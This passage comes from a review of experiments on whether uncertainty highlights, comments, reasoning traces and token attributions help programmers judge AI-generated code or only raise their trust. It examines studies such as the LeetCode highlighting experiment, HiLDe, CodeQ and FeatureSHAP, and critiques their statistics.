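The error was about equally common with every display, but the people who made it with edit highlights submitted their code sooner. They may have relied too much on the highlights, fixing the highlighted character and assuming they were finished. The difference could also be due to chance, because the times in the table come from eight people in total. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave the question to later research. They also raise the more general possibility that highlights only shift misplaced trust from the code to the highlights.

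Participants had working tests for every puzzle, which programmers often lack in their jobs. Without tests, good highlights might help more, because they could be the first warning that something is wrong. But misleading or missing highlights would do more harm, because no failing test would prompt the programmer to look again.

The puzzles are also less demanding than much professional work. They are short and self-contained, and their answers are judged only on correctness, not on security or ease of maintenance.

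### What the programmers thought of the highlights

Participants rated the edit highlights clearly higher than the generation-probability highlights, but the edit highlights still averaged only 3.92, just below the midpoint of the seven-point scale. Vasconcelos and colleagues wrote in the abstract of a 2022 workshop paper that participants "strongly preferred" the edit highlights, but the results in the final paper are weaker. When participants ranked the three tools, 13 put the one with edit highlights first, 9 the one without highlights and 8 the one with generation-probability highlights. The difference in rankings was only marginally significant (p = 0.068).

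The rankings are a poor measure of the highlights because each person saw each display with only one puzzle, so a tool's rank depended a lot on how good its code was. One participant ranked the tool with edit highlights last by a long way because the tool with generation-probability highlights had produced Python code that worked. Another said the generation-probability tool had reasonable code but bad highlights.

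The interviews help explain why even accurate highlights got lukewarm ratings. One participant liked being pointed to the right place but could not tell whether to delete the highlighted code, add something to it or rewrite the line. Another wanted to see an explanation when hovering over the highlight. The generation-probability highlights had a more basic problem, which was their frequency. One participant remembered seeing one every two or three lines and said they had ignored them all as noise.

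The researchers then showed participants pictures of five alternative designs. The participants' reactions are predictions, like those in the earlier interviews, but these participants had just spent half an hour trying to fix highlighted code.

Most participants disliked a single score for the whole suggestion because it would not help them find the error, and they saw little difference between 80 and 90 percent. One said a low score would make them discard the suggestion and write the code themselves. Some also found highlights on single tokens distracting and suggested marking whole lines or blocks that each do a specific job.

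Participants almost unanimously rejected exact probabilities. One said they would spend no more than a minute, or even half a minute, on a suggestion, and would not use that time to work out what the numbers meant. Several preferred lighter and darker shades, which would help them decide what to check first in a long piece of code. Some also liked the idea of a slider or a few buttons to control how much the tool highlights.

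More surprisingly, the participants also saw little use in a menu of alternative tokens, although similar menus had helped some of the IBM engineers notice a logic error. These participants expected to use the menu for small repairs, and one pointed out that typing a missing colon is faster than choosing it from a list. They thought alternatives for a whole line or block would be more useful. Most also disliked highlights that changed automatically as they edited, and would rather press a button to update them.

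Some participants misunderstood what the highlights were for. A few equated uncertainty with error, and one of them thought the tool should not show code it had identified as wrong. Several assumed that code without highlights was correct, which is dangerous when code is missing. One participant did notice this problem, saying that a suggestion's only fault was a missing case. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest marking the margin beside places where code may be missing, but they did not test this.

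### A later experiment that adds alternatives and explanations

*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that combines highlights with several features that participants in the earlier studies had asked for. The assistant marks a few tokens in each suggestion. When the user selects one, the assistant shows other versions of that line, each with a short note on how it differs from the original. If the user picks another version, the model rewrites the code that follows.

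The researchers started from entropy and met the familiar problems: early test users saw too many marks on harmless choices, while some popular but unsuitable library functions got none. To deal with this, the tool works in three steps:

1. For each likely alternative to a token, the code model writes out the rest of the line.
2. A second, smaller model compares this line with the original and scores from 0 to 1 how much the change matters.
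3. The tool uses these scores to adjust the probabilities of the alternatives and calculates the entropy again.

In the pass-mark function, this should remove the mark on `total`, since renaming a variable doesn't change what the code does. It might also mark `>`, if the second model detects how much `>=` would change the result. Unlike the edit model, this method doesn't need anyone to have repaired the code beforehand.

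The 18 participants, 16 students and two professional engineers, all used AI assistants at least a few times a week. Each did two short tasks with HiLDe and two with a comparison tool that used the same code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but offered up to five versions of the whole suggestion instead of highlights. The researchers chose tasks for which the model was likely to write insecure code, such as storing a password in a database and reading a user's name in C. They did not tell participants to think about security, but asked them to write code they would be comfortable publishing.

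Code finished with HiLDe had 31 percent fewer security faults than code finished with the comparison tool (an average of 2.67 versus 3.89, p = 0.01). Participants also made more deliberate corrections to insecure code with HiLDe (71 percent of 42). Nearly all of the finished programs (70 of 72) passed the basic tests supplied with the tasks, so these tests did not reveal the security faults. In the LeetCode experiment, by contrast, participants could always see from failing tests that something was wrong.

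The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the highlights, because the comparison tool also lacked the line-by-line alternatives and the notes. In the password task, the comparison tool suggested only an insecure way to protect the password, and every participant who used it ended up with an insecure method. HiLDe's menu included safer methods. To isolate the effect of the highlights, researchers would need to test a version with the same menus on every token but no highlights.

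The think-aloud recordings suggest that the highlights did play a part. One participant saw a mark on `scanf`, a C function for reading input, and guessed that it marked a place where they might want something safer. They opened the menu, read a note about a function that limits the length of the input, and chose it. A participant using the comparison tool vaguely remembered that `scanf` was insecure, looked through alternatives that included safe ones, and still accepted an insecure one. The mark led the first participant to the menu, and the note gave them a reason to change the code. These are only two people, but this fits the complaint in the LeetCode study that a highlight alone does not tell anyone what to do.

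The menus could also limit what people fixed. One task required the code to open only files in a permitted folder. Participants often chose an alternative that blocked one way around this rule but not another, and nobody using HiLDe applied the function that would have blocked both. The only person who fully fixed the problem was using the comparison tool and had first read documentation online. As with the missing edge case in Base 7, a partial fix may have made people think the problem was solved.

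Participants also worked more slowly with HiLDe, spending an average of 76 seconds on a suggestion before accepting it, versus 36 with the comparison tool. They took about two minutes longer per task, although this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). Anaya González and colleagues regard the slower pace as a benefit because people were thinking about the code. That seems fair for a password system, but several participants said they would prefer the simpler tool when they wanted a quick answer. Ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly, though three people found the highlights and menus overwhelming at times.

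The experiment's results on trust are less clear. Participants were equally confident in their solutions with both tools, but their code was better with HiLDe, so Anaya González and colleagues conclude that people judged their work more accurately with it. But equal confidence in better code does not show that anyone had become better at judging it. The paper also describes trust in AI code as significantly higher with HiLDe, but the averages it reports are 3.39 for HiLDe and 3.72 for the comparison tool, so this result is unusable until the text or the numbers are corrected.

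The researchers also adjusted the second model's instructions slightly to bring out security decisions, then tested the tool on security tasks. This is a milder form of the edit model's advantage. A tool with more general instructions might mark fewer of the tokens that mattered in these tasks.

### The lack of replications

As of October 2026, no published replication of the LeetCode experiment with a current model appears to exist. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (September 2026) still relies on that one study as evidence that highlighting tokens by generation probability did not change what programmers did.

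The positive half of the result has also reached designers. Microsoft's design guidance page *Visual uncertainty highlighting* presents the edit highlights as an example of how to show users what an AI system can and cannot do well. Four of the five researchers behind the experiment worked at Microsoft, and the fifth was an intern there. Microsoft also notes that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with the system's users.

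## Controlled experiments on whether explanations improve or merely raise trust

Besides highlighting parts of generated code, an assistant can explain it by describing it in words, giving reasons for a recommendation, or showing the reasoning text the model wrote before it answered. Any of these explanations might help developers tell correct output from incorrect output, or might only make them more likely to accept whatever they see. To find out which, researchers have to report how often people accept each kind of output. Few programming experiments report both rates, and most of the evidence comes from other tasks.

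### Programmers judging assertions, with and without comments

In the closest programming experiment, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (July 2026), Kaufman, Murali and colleagues asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge assertions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a condition is false, and these checked a function's result. For the pass-mark function, an assertion might require that the count not exceed the number of scores.

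Each participant judged ten assertions, some correct and some incorrect. Some assertions had no comment. Others had a plain English comment that matched the assertion exactly, left out one of its conditions, added a condition, or left out one and added another. These comments explained the output itself, so they were not attributions.

Programmers accepted 74 percent of the correct assertions and 51 percent of the incorrect ones, which gives a $d'$ of only about 0.6. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. In the worst case, the function returned one copy of each value that two lists share, but the assertion expected a copy for every time the value appeared in the first list. For `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`, but the assertion requires `[1, 1]`. Only 10 percent of the people who saw this assertion recognised that it was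 wrong.

Even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy over no comment, and the result was similar for correct and incorrect assertions. Kaufman and colleagues had preregistered the opposite prediction. The null result is not strong evidence, though, because roughly 145 judgments for each kind of comment were enough to reliably detect a difference of about 16 percentage points, but not one of 5 or 10.

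Incomplete comments may have done harm. People who read them judged 54 percent of assertions correctly, significantly fewer than people who read exact comments (p = 0.037, without correction for multiple comparisons). They were also more confident than people who saw no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5, p = 0.005). Accuracy without a comment was 63 percent, but Kaufman and colleagues describe that comparison as anecdotal. An incomplete comment could mislead by leaving out an edge case. "Counts the students who passed" sounds right for the pass-mark function with either `>` or `>=`, so it gives a developer no reason to consider a student who scored exactly the pass mark.

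The models are old, but their age matters less here than in a test of the models themselves, because the researchers chose which assertions were right and which were wrong.

### Reasons and highlights in code review

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, tested explanations that include highlighted code. In May 2025, they had 34 people who knew Python each review nine real changes to an open-source project, with advice from GPT-4o. For three changes, participants saw only a recommendation to accept or reject. For another three they also saw the model's reasons, and for the other three they saw the reasons plus highlights on the relevant code. Pointing at a highlight brought up a longer explanation. GPT-4o chose the highlights when the researchers asked it to explain its feedback, so they may not show what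 influenced its recommendation.

Average trust rose from 3.41 out of 5 with the bare recommendation to 3.77 with reasons and 3.99 with both reasons and highlights. Only the difference between the first and last was significant after correction. Agreement with the AI was also lowest with the bare recommendation, but it was highest with reasons alone, where people followed the AI in 89 percent of their decisions. Gao and colleagues suggest that the fullest explanations may have led developers to question the AI more.

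That would be an improvement if the recommendations they questioned were wrong, but agreement alone doesn't show whether they were. An error in the random assignment also paired some sets of changes with certain displays more often than with others, so part of the difference may come from the code under review.

Li and colleagues found that AI-written comments significantly influenced how much AI-generated code programmers adopted, regardless of expertise. Their experiment leaves a similar gap, because they measured adoption by how closely the submitted code resembled the AI's code, so keeping a faulty line also counted as adoption.

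### Arguments and reasoning traces on exam questions

Palod and colleagues' study of false trust did separate right answers from wrong ones, but it used questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges rather than programming tasks. The answers came from the model DeepSeek R1. The 125 participants had finished high school, so they knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

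The table shows how often each group of 25 accepted right and wrong answers. The last column gives the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the paper calls false trust.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| The model's raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
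| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments made people accept answers whether or not they were right, but their figures only partly support this. The raw reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, so its $d'$ was as high as that of the two-sided arguments. They also report that false trust was higher with reasoning traces and one-sided arguments than with the answer alone, but in their table the answer alone has the highest rate.

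People shown two-sided arguments accepted wrong answers least often, at a rate 7 points below that of people shown the answer alone. However, each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the standard error of that difference is also about 7 points. The evidence for the 4-point rise with one-sided arguments is weaker still. The best-supported result is that raw reasoning and one-sided arguments made people accept more right answers. It is unclear whether they also made people accept more wrong ones.

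Two-sided arguments are still worth trying on code, because they give the reader something specific to check. For the pass-mark function, a useful counterargument would be that "at least" includes the pass mark itself. But a model could instead list generic doubts. In one example from the paper, the case against a correct calculus answer consisted mostly of mistakes someone might have made.

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, again not on programming. In this preregistered study, 559 people solved ten logic problems in the style of the American law school admission test, with an AI chat beside each problem. Of these, 187 saw only the AI's answer, 189 saw a summary of its reasoning with the answer, and 183 saw the full reasoning first and had to press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the AI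 models performed equally well, and the AI's answer was wrong on half of them.

The researchers had predicted that showing people either a summary of the AI's reasoning or the full reasoning would improve their scores. Summaries made no difference to scores, but people who saw them trusted the AI more and found it more pleasant to use. Full reasoning lowered scores compared with the answer alone. All three groups greatly overestimated how well they had done, especially the group that saw the full reasoning.

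The result for summaries is easier to interpret than the one for full reasoning, because the summary and answer-only groups both used GPT-5. The full reasoning came from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5 doesn't reveal its own. The lower scores in the full-reasoning group could reflect the length of the text, the model's writing style, or the extra button. Changes in reliance may also not show up in total scores, because the AI was wrong on half the problems and the gains and losses from following it more often could cancel out.

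Fernandes and colleagues also found that overestimation was linked more closely to how pleasant the tool seemed to people than to how much they trusted it. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a well-designed display can leave people feeling they have done well when they haven't.

By contrast, one small study, *LLM4Trust* (2026), found that a language model's explanations raised accuracy by 29 percent and confidence by 25 percent. Its 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far one party should trust another, with and without the explanations. But if most of the explanations led to the right answer, the volunteers would have improved simply by believing them.

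### Highlighted words in news items

The closest experiment to a test of token-level code explanations comes from a master's thesis at Leiden University. In *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, Yao (2026) had 70 people judge whether 25 short news items were true or fake. They gave a first answer, saw an AI classifier's verdict, and answered again. Yao deliberately set a high error rate, with wrong verdicts for 10 of the 25 items.

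Each participant worked on five items in each of five conditions. The first had no AI advice. The second showed the classifier's verdict and a score. The third added SHAP attributions, colouring the words that had pushed the classifier towards "true" or "fake". In the fourth, participants revealed the 24 strongest highlights three at a time. The fifth added a warning that the model might fail on satire or unfamiliar events.

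| Display | Final answer matched right advice | Final answer matched wrong advice | Switched to the AI's wrong answer | Median time on the display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 91.4% | 60.7% | 32.1% | 2.6 s |
| All highlights at once | 91.0% | 61.4% | 32.9% | 4.0 s |
| Highlights in steps | 94.3% | 58.6% | 22.1% | 7.8 s |
| Highlights in steps, with warning | 87.6% | 52.1% | 27.1% | 8.8 s |

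Showing all the highlights at once had almost the same effect as showing the verdict alone. When the AI was wrong, the odds of ending up with its answer were 1.04 times as high with the highlights (95 percent interval 0.72 to 1.50), so a modest benefit or harm is still possible. Between the first and second answers, confidence rose by 8 points out of 100 with the highlights and 5 points with the verdict alone, while accuracy fell in both conditions.

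People typically spent only about a second and a half longer on the highlighted version, so many may have ignored the colours. Yao did not check whether people noticed or understood the colours.

Revealing the highlights in steps has better results in the table than showing them all at once, but the evidence is weak. The odds of switching to wrong advice were 0.71 times as high, with an interval from 0.40 to 1.27. People also spent longer on the screen when the highlights appeared in steps, and the extra time alone could have made them more careful. The warning seems to have made people somewhat more suspicious of both good and bad advice, although the comparisons with the version without a warning were inconclusive.

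*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, also found that highlighting passages had no notable effect on overreliance. People who saw wrong advice from the AI made more mistakes than people without AI. When participants saw only the AI's label and it was wrong, experienced tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and people recruited online were wrong 76 percent of the time.

### What carries over to code

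The people judging news items and exam answers could rely on little besides their own knowledge and the explanation. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose participants who couldn't check the answers. Programmers can run the code, and a failing test is better evidence than any explanation. With good tests, a persuasive explanation should do less harm to a programmer than to someone reading the news. A highlight then only needs to help the developer find a fault they already know about.

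But programmers don't always run code, or learn much when they do. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) compared programmers who had an editor that displays a program's values as it runs with programmers who did not. On one task, three people without the display accepted a suggestion that was mostly correct, and one of them had never run it. Others tried to check the suggestions but couldn't get the program to display what they needed. *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments* (2025), a literature review, suggests that such displays could reduce both overreliance and needless rejection by making checking easier. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites one study in which looking over the output worked as a check and another in which it made people overconfident in wrong results.

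Tests also miss faults, such as the edge case in Base 7, and developers then look further only if they suspect something. Kaufman and colleagues watched ten more developers think aloud as they judged assertions. In 18 of the 29 cases where developers decided an assertion was wrong, they worked through an example that would make it fail. In 14 of those 18, they already had doubts and used the example to confirm them. If programmers usually work this way, an explanation that removes their doubts also stops them from checking. For example, a developer who sees no mark on the `>` in the pass-mark function may never try a score equal to the pass mark.

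Explanations did not seem to make people hurry in these experiments. Programmers spent about 20 seconds longer on an assertion with an exact comment than on one without a comment, and in the code review experiment the time did not differ significantly. But they may have spent that time reading the explanation, which does not replace testing the code. To find out whether marks replace testing, researchers would have to count the tests developers run with and without marks.

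Explanations could instead make checking easier. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier experiments, not on programming, in which explanations stopped people from accepting wrong suggestions only if the explanations made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. In another experiment it describes, explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while links to sources encouraged people to accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. For code, the equivalent of a source might be an input the developer can run the code on, such as a list containing one student with exactly the pass mark. Some evidence from programming supports this. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites work in which people with little programming experience used plain-language explanations to understand and repair generated code, especially when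 the explanations showed what the code did as it ran.

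## Studies in which developers judge attributions and counterfactuals

The experiments on code so far tested confidence signals, comments and written reasons. Researchers have mostly studied attributions and counterfactual explanations by showing developers a few examples and asking what they thought. An early study at Facebook also checked whether engineers reached the right decision.

### Counterfactuals for warnings about code changes

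In 2021, Cito and colleagues developed their method for three classifiers that made yes-or-no predictions about proposed code changes. The first predicted whether the change would slow the software down, the second whether the change's test plan should include a screenshot, and the third whether the change might let untrusted data spread through the program. All three were BERT-type networks, which have an older design that classifies text and fills in blanks but doesn't write programs.

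Let $P$ be the code change, $\pi(P)$ an altered version of it, $M$ the classifier's verdict and $G$ the right answer. The alteration is a counterfactual explanation if

$$M(P) \neq M(\pi(P)), \qquad G(P) \neq G(\pi(P)), \qquad \pi(P) \sim \mathcal{D}.$$

The first condition requires the classifier's verdict to flip. The second requires the right answer to flip too, which rules out alterations that merely cause a misclassification. The third requires the altered code to resemble $\mathcal{D}$, the kind of code the classifier was trained on. Software can't enforce the second condition, because it has no access to the right answer. Cito and colleagues argue that alterations that flip an accurate classifier's verdict will usually satisfy it anyway, since the verdict and the right answer tend to change together.

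The search first blanks out one token at a time, and a second model fills in the blank. If no replacement flips the verdict, the search pairs the most promising token with each of the others in turn and tries replacing both at once. It can then go on to larger sets.

In this invented example, a programmer submits a change in which `-` marks a deleted line and `+` an added one:

```
- users = load_active(path)
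+ users = load_all(path)
  for u in users:
+     save(u)
```

Suppose that the classifier puts the chance of a slowdown at 0.80 and issues a warning above 0.5.

| Replacement | Estimated chance of a slowdown | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | Yes |
| `path` becomes `file` | 0.79 | Yes |
| `save` becomes `print` | 0.66 | Yes |
| `load_all` becomes `load_active` | 0.58 | Yes |
| The last two together | 0.31 | No |

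No single replacement removes the warning, so the search keeps `load_all`, which came closest, and tries replacing it together with other tokens. Replacing both `load_all` and `save` removes the warning. The programmer then knows that the warning depends on loading every user and saving each one, and can ignore `path`. In Facebook's `genHandle` example, one replacement was enough.

Before the main study, Cito and colleagues showed early explanations to three engineers and revised the search in response to their complaints. The engineers saw no sense in renaming a class in one place but not elsewhere, so the search now replaces every occurrence of a name. Replacements at opposite ends of a long code change also confused them, so the method prefers replacements that are close together.

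The main study also had only three participants, all software engineers or research scientists at Facebook. It covered 30 randomly sampled cases. The published percentages imply that 20 were about slowdowns and 10 about screenshots.

Participants called the explanations useful in 25 of the 30 cases, including 9 where they called them very useful. Most complaints were about replacements that made no sense, such as a call to a method that the class doesn't have. One explanation contained too many replacements, a side effect of changing every occurrence of a name.

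The second question was how participants used the explanations to tell true warnings from false ones. They thought aloud as they decided, and were right in 26 of the 30 cases. Explanations of true warnings tended to point to code they already suspected, which one participant remarked could be confirmation bias. The best clue that a warning was false was an unreasonable explanation. Cito and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a warning about speed that disappears only if the programmer replaces a call that displays a dialog box. An engineer who knows that the call doesn't affect speed can dismiss the warning.

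An unconvincing explanation can therefore help by making a developer doubt a wrong warning. Similarly, in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, reasoning that people found unhelpful often came with a wrong answer. But an absurd explanation does not always mean that the classifier is wrong, because the second model, which fills in the blanks, can also produce nonsense. The nonexistent method may be an example. A developer who dismisses every warning that has an odd explanation will then dismiss some true ones.

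The score of 26 out of 30 is also hard to interpret without a comparison. No one judged the warnings without seeing explanations, and engineers who knew the code might have done nearly as well without them. The paper doesn't report how many warnings were true. If 26 were, someone who believed every warning would have got the same score. Even if the 30 decisions were independent, which is unlikely with three people, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 70 to 95 percent.

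The third question was whether the explanations matched experts' reasons. A team at Facebook had already written down why it judged that certain changes might spread untrusted data. Cito and colleagues sampled 30 of these changes, but the search found an explanation with five or fewer replaced tokens for only 11 of them. They consider longer explanations practically useless, so developers would have had no usable explanation for the other 19.

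For 10 of the 11 changes, at least one of the top five explanations agreed with the experts, meaning at least half of the tokens overlapped. This test is generous because the search typically found about 15 explanations per change, and 124 for one of them, which gave plenty of chances for a match. Two of the researchers also had to decide which tokens the experts' sentences referred to.

A simpler method, which deletes tokens until the verdict flips, found nothing for 4 of the 11 changes. It won or tied in 2 cases, and the replacement method won or tied in 10, when results were judged first by agreement with the experts and then by brevity. The comparison somewhat favours the replacement method because it excludes the changes for which that method failed.

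The search took about 30 seconds for a small change and up to ten minutes for a very large one. Facebook could run it in the background and attach the result to a code review, but it was too slow for suggestions in an editor.

### Token scores grouped by syntax

In *Evaluating and Explaining Large Language Models for Code Using Syntactic Structures*, Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023) used more participants than the previous study but asked them only for ratings. They tested AsC-Viz, a display that arranges generation probabilities by the structure of the code, as TokenScope later did. Because it shows these probabilities, AsC-Viz is a confidence signal and not an attribution.

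AsC-Viz uses a syntax tree, the diagram that a parser makes of a program. The leaves are individual symbols, and the branches are larger units such as expressions, loops and functions. Each branch gets a value that summarises the probabilities of the tokens below it, with blue for high values and red for low ones.

The choice of summary statistic can matter a lot. In the paper's example, the five tokens of a parameter list have probabilities of 0.07, 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The diagram shows the mean, 0.23, for the list, but according to the text, the study used the median, which would be 0.10.

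The researchers collected 40 responses. They randomly assigned participants to one of four surveys, each with four Python functions that a 1.3-billion-parameter model had completed. One survey had no display. Each of the others showed a row of tokens with their probabilities, a partial tree with only the branches, or a complete tree that also included the tokens. The table gives the share of people who agreed or strongly agreed with each description.

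| Display | Useful | Readable | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row of tokens | 57% | 29% | 43% |
| Partial tree | 43% | 57% | 14% |
| Complete tree | 50% | 17% | 67% |

People preferred the partial tree for readability, but the plain row of tokens got the most votes for usefulness. Palacio and colleagues still conclude that people preferred the partial tree. In the paper's text, they report that 29 percent found the partial tree useful, which is too low because it leaves out the people who strongly agreed.

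None of these differences is reliable, though. The paper doesn't give the group sizes, but every percentage for the row of tokens and the partial tree is a multiple of one seventh, and every percentage for the complete tree is a multiple of one sixth. Only six or seven people may have seen each display, so the gap between 57 and 43 percent could be a difference of one person.

Participants particularly liked seeing where the parser failed on the generated code. They said this helped explain why the model had gone wrong. But most code editors already underline syntax errors without using a language model's probabilities.

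Palacio, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024) present a later version of the approach, ASTrust, in *Towards More Trustworthy and Interpretable LLMs for Code through Syntax-Grounded Explanations*. *Protocode* (2025), which builds on it, describes two levels of explanation in ASTrust. For one program, ASTrust scores every part of the syntax tree. For a large collection of programs, it averages the scores within broad categories, such as decisions, which include `if` statements.

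The 2024 paper reports that users generally found the displays useful for understanding how trustworthy the model's predictions were. They may have misjudged this, however, because the scores come from generation probabilities, which can miss faults like the `>` in the pass-mark function.

### Rationales grouped into programming concepts

CodeQ, the tool by Khati and colleagues, does explain what the model drew on. It uses the greedy search of Vafa and colleagues, which builds a rationale one token at a time. If $w_t$ is the token to explain and $r_k$ is the rationale after $k$ steps, the next step is

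$$r_{k+1} = r_k \cup \Bigl\{\arg\max_{j \notin r_k} P(w_t \mid w_{r_k}, w_j)\Bigr\}.$$

Each step tries every input token $j$ that is not yet in the rationale.

The greedy search takes almost 3,500 runs of the model to find a seven-token rationale for a 500-token input. That is more than Khati and colleagues estimate for SHAP, which they rejected partly because of the computation it requires. But each run of the greedy search processes only a handful of tokens.

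CodeQ then turns the rationales into a more general picture of the model:

1. It records in a large table which earlier tokens belong to the rationale of each later token.
2. It replaces the tokens with programming concepts, so that `if`, for example, counts as a conditional. The table now shows which concepts the model used to produce which others.
3. It repeats the process 30 times per prompt and combines the tables from many prompts, for instance by averaging them.

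Khati and colleagues argue that the second step extracts a clear signal from noisy data because it roughly halves the entropy of the rationales, from 18–21 bits to about 10. This argument is weak, since merging categories can never increase entropy. For example, four equally common tokens have an entropy of 2 bits, and sorting them into two pairs lowers it to 1 bit whether or not the pairs make sense. The opinions of people who saw the concepts are better evidence that the grouping helps.

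The researchers contacted 86 people with relevant experience and kept 37 complete responses, 15 from researchers and 22 from students. The survey contained five Python completions from codeparrot-small, which has 110 million parameters, and five Java tests from BART-large, which has 400 million. Even the open models with 7 billion parameters used in the evaluations without participants are more than 60 times the size of codeparrot-small, so the results provide little evidence about how current assistants reason.

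Participants first marked the tokens they thought were responsible for an output. They then saw CodeQ's explanation and rated how much they agreed with it.

| | Python completion | Java tests |
|---|---|---|
| Found the explanations informative | 78% | 79% |
| Found the diagrams easy to read | 52% | 59% |
| Agreed with the rationales | 53.6% | 62% |
| Overlap with participants' own choices | 0.074 | 0.306 |

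The last row uses the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of tokens that two sets share by the number of different tokens in both sets together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If a participant and the rationale each select seven tokens and share one, there are 13 different tokens in total, so the similarity is 1/13, or 0.077. That is about the level for Python completion. Two sets of seven tokens picked at random from a 50-token input would also share one token on average. The figure of 0.306 for the Java tests lies between the similarity for three shared tokens (3/11, or 0.27) and four (4/10, or 0.40).

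However, a low score need not mean disagreement. If the participant marks a single token and the rationale contains that token and 12 others, the similarity is again 1/13. This participant might say that the rationale was right but too long. It would help to know what share of the participants' tokens the rationales contained.

Khati and colleagues interpret the low overlap as a gap between the model's reasoning and people's. That is quite possible with such small models, especially since eight of the ten outputs in the survey were wrong, and people who know the correct answer should find the reasoning behind a wrong one strange.

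The agreement with the Python rationales is more surprising, at as high as 53.6 percent, because the rationales had so little in common with the tokens participants had chosen a few minutes earlier. Participants seem to have accepted many explanations that they would not have come up with themselves. Marking tokens before seeing the explanation is therefore a stricter test than rating it afterwards. Eye-tracking studies similarly record which tokens programmers look at.

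In the same survey, 89 percent of participants said CodeQ would help with further training of a model, and 84 percent said it would help with interpreting the model's output. Only 56 percent thought it would help with debugging a model, and 22 percent disagreed that it would. Most of the uses listed in the survey are tasks for people who build models, not for programmers checking a suggestion.

Some participants said that token-by-token explanations were too detailed and that the concepts helped. But participants saw no other display for comparison, and those in the AsC-Viz survey rated the row of single tokens useful at least as often as the trees. Khati and colleagues plan to build CodeQ into an editor and warn against drawing conclusions about everyday work before someone tests it there.

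### Attributions to phrases of the request

FeatureSHAP, which Vitale and colleagues published in December 2025, also groups tokens, but it does so before it calculates anything. For code generation, it works in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, divides the request into phrases without changing any words.
2. The tool deletes different combinations of phrases and has the code model answer what is left of the request.
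3. It scores each new program from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the original program.
4. It uses SHAP's averaging rule to give each phrase a share of the credit. The shares add up to 1.

Grouping tokens into phrases greatly reduces the computation. A request of 200 tokens has $2^{200}$ possible subsets, but only 256 if the tokens are grouped into eight phrases. The tool needs only the model's input and output, so it also works with commercial models whose probabilities are not available. The tool can also explain summaries of existing code, by deleting statements from the code.

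The third step can give too little credit to words that determine whether the code is correct, because its similarity score, CodeBLEU, compares the wording, syntax and data flow of two programs. Suppose a model correctly writes `>=` in the pass-mark function but writes `>` when "at least" is removed from the request. The two programs differ by one operator, so they get a high similarity score and "at least" gets almost no credit, even though the function is wrong without it. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that CodeBLEU may not show whether two programs behave alike.

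Before asking anyone's opinion, the researchers tested whether the tool gives low scores to irrelevant text. They added a nonsense sentence to each request, such as one about zebras finding their way through caves, and kept only the cases where the output did not change. Across two tasks and four models, the nonsense sentence got an average share of 0.01 to 0.05, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 under random scoring.

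In a harder version of the test, the irrelevant phrase came from another request in the same collection. This time Vitale and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini estimate each phrase's importance from the request and the output. The irrelevant phrase received an average score of 0.009 to 0.035 from FeatureSHAP and 0.014 to 0.031 from GPT-5-mini. FeatureSHAP did significantly better in six of eight comparisons, but the averages were close. Vitale and colleagues point out that GPT-5-mini can identify a phrase that doesn't belong without any information about what influenced the other model. A method can therefore score well on this test by guessing sensibly. The test also checks only whether an irrelevant phrase gets a low score, so the phrases with the highest scores could still be the wrong ones.

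The researchers recruited the survey's 37 participants through their academic contacts. About 70 percent were doctoral or master's students and only seven worked in industry, although the paper calls them practitioners. Each participant saw three programs and three code summaries generated by GPT-4.1-nano, a small model that was available in GitHub Copilot.

Participants rated each explanation on a five-point scale. One question was whether the most strongly highlighted parts mattered most to the output, which the paper treats as a measure of faithfulness. Other questions were about usefulness, such as whether the highlighting would help them accept, modify or reject the output. The median was 4 for both faithfulness and usefulness, and most ratings were between 3 and 5. For one of the generated programs, the median faithfulness rating was only 3.

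Some of the examples were easy to agree with. In one, the model summarised a function called `create_instance` as creating an instance and waiting for the operation to finish. The highlighting gave 46 percent of the credit to the line with the function's name and none to a line that stores the name of the operation, which a reader of the summary would expect.

In comments on the generated programs, several participants said they liked seeing whether the model had taken each requirement into account, and one said they would have rewritten the request after seeing which parts the model emphasised. Another worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but missed the rest. Some participants in the LeetCode experiment made this kind of mistake by assuming that unmarked code was correct.

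Vitale and colleagues reply that the explanations should support developers' judgement, not replace it. But participants only predicted whether the highlighting would help them decide. The researchers did not compare participants' decisions with the correct ones, so the survey can't show whether the tool would prevent more mistakes than it causes.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

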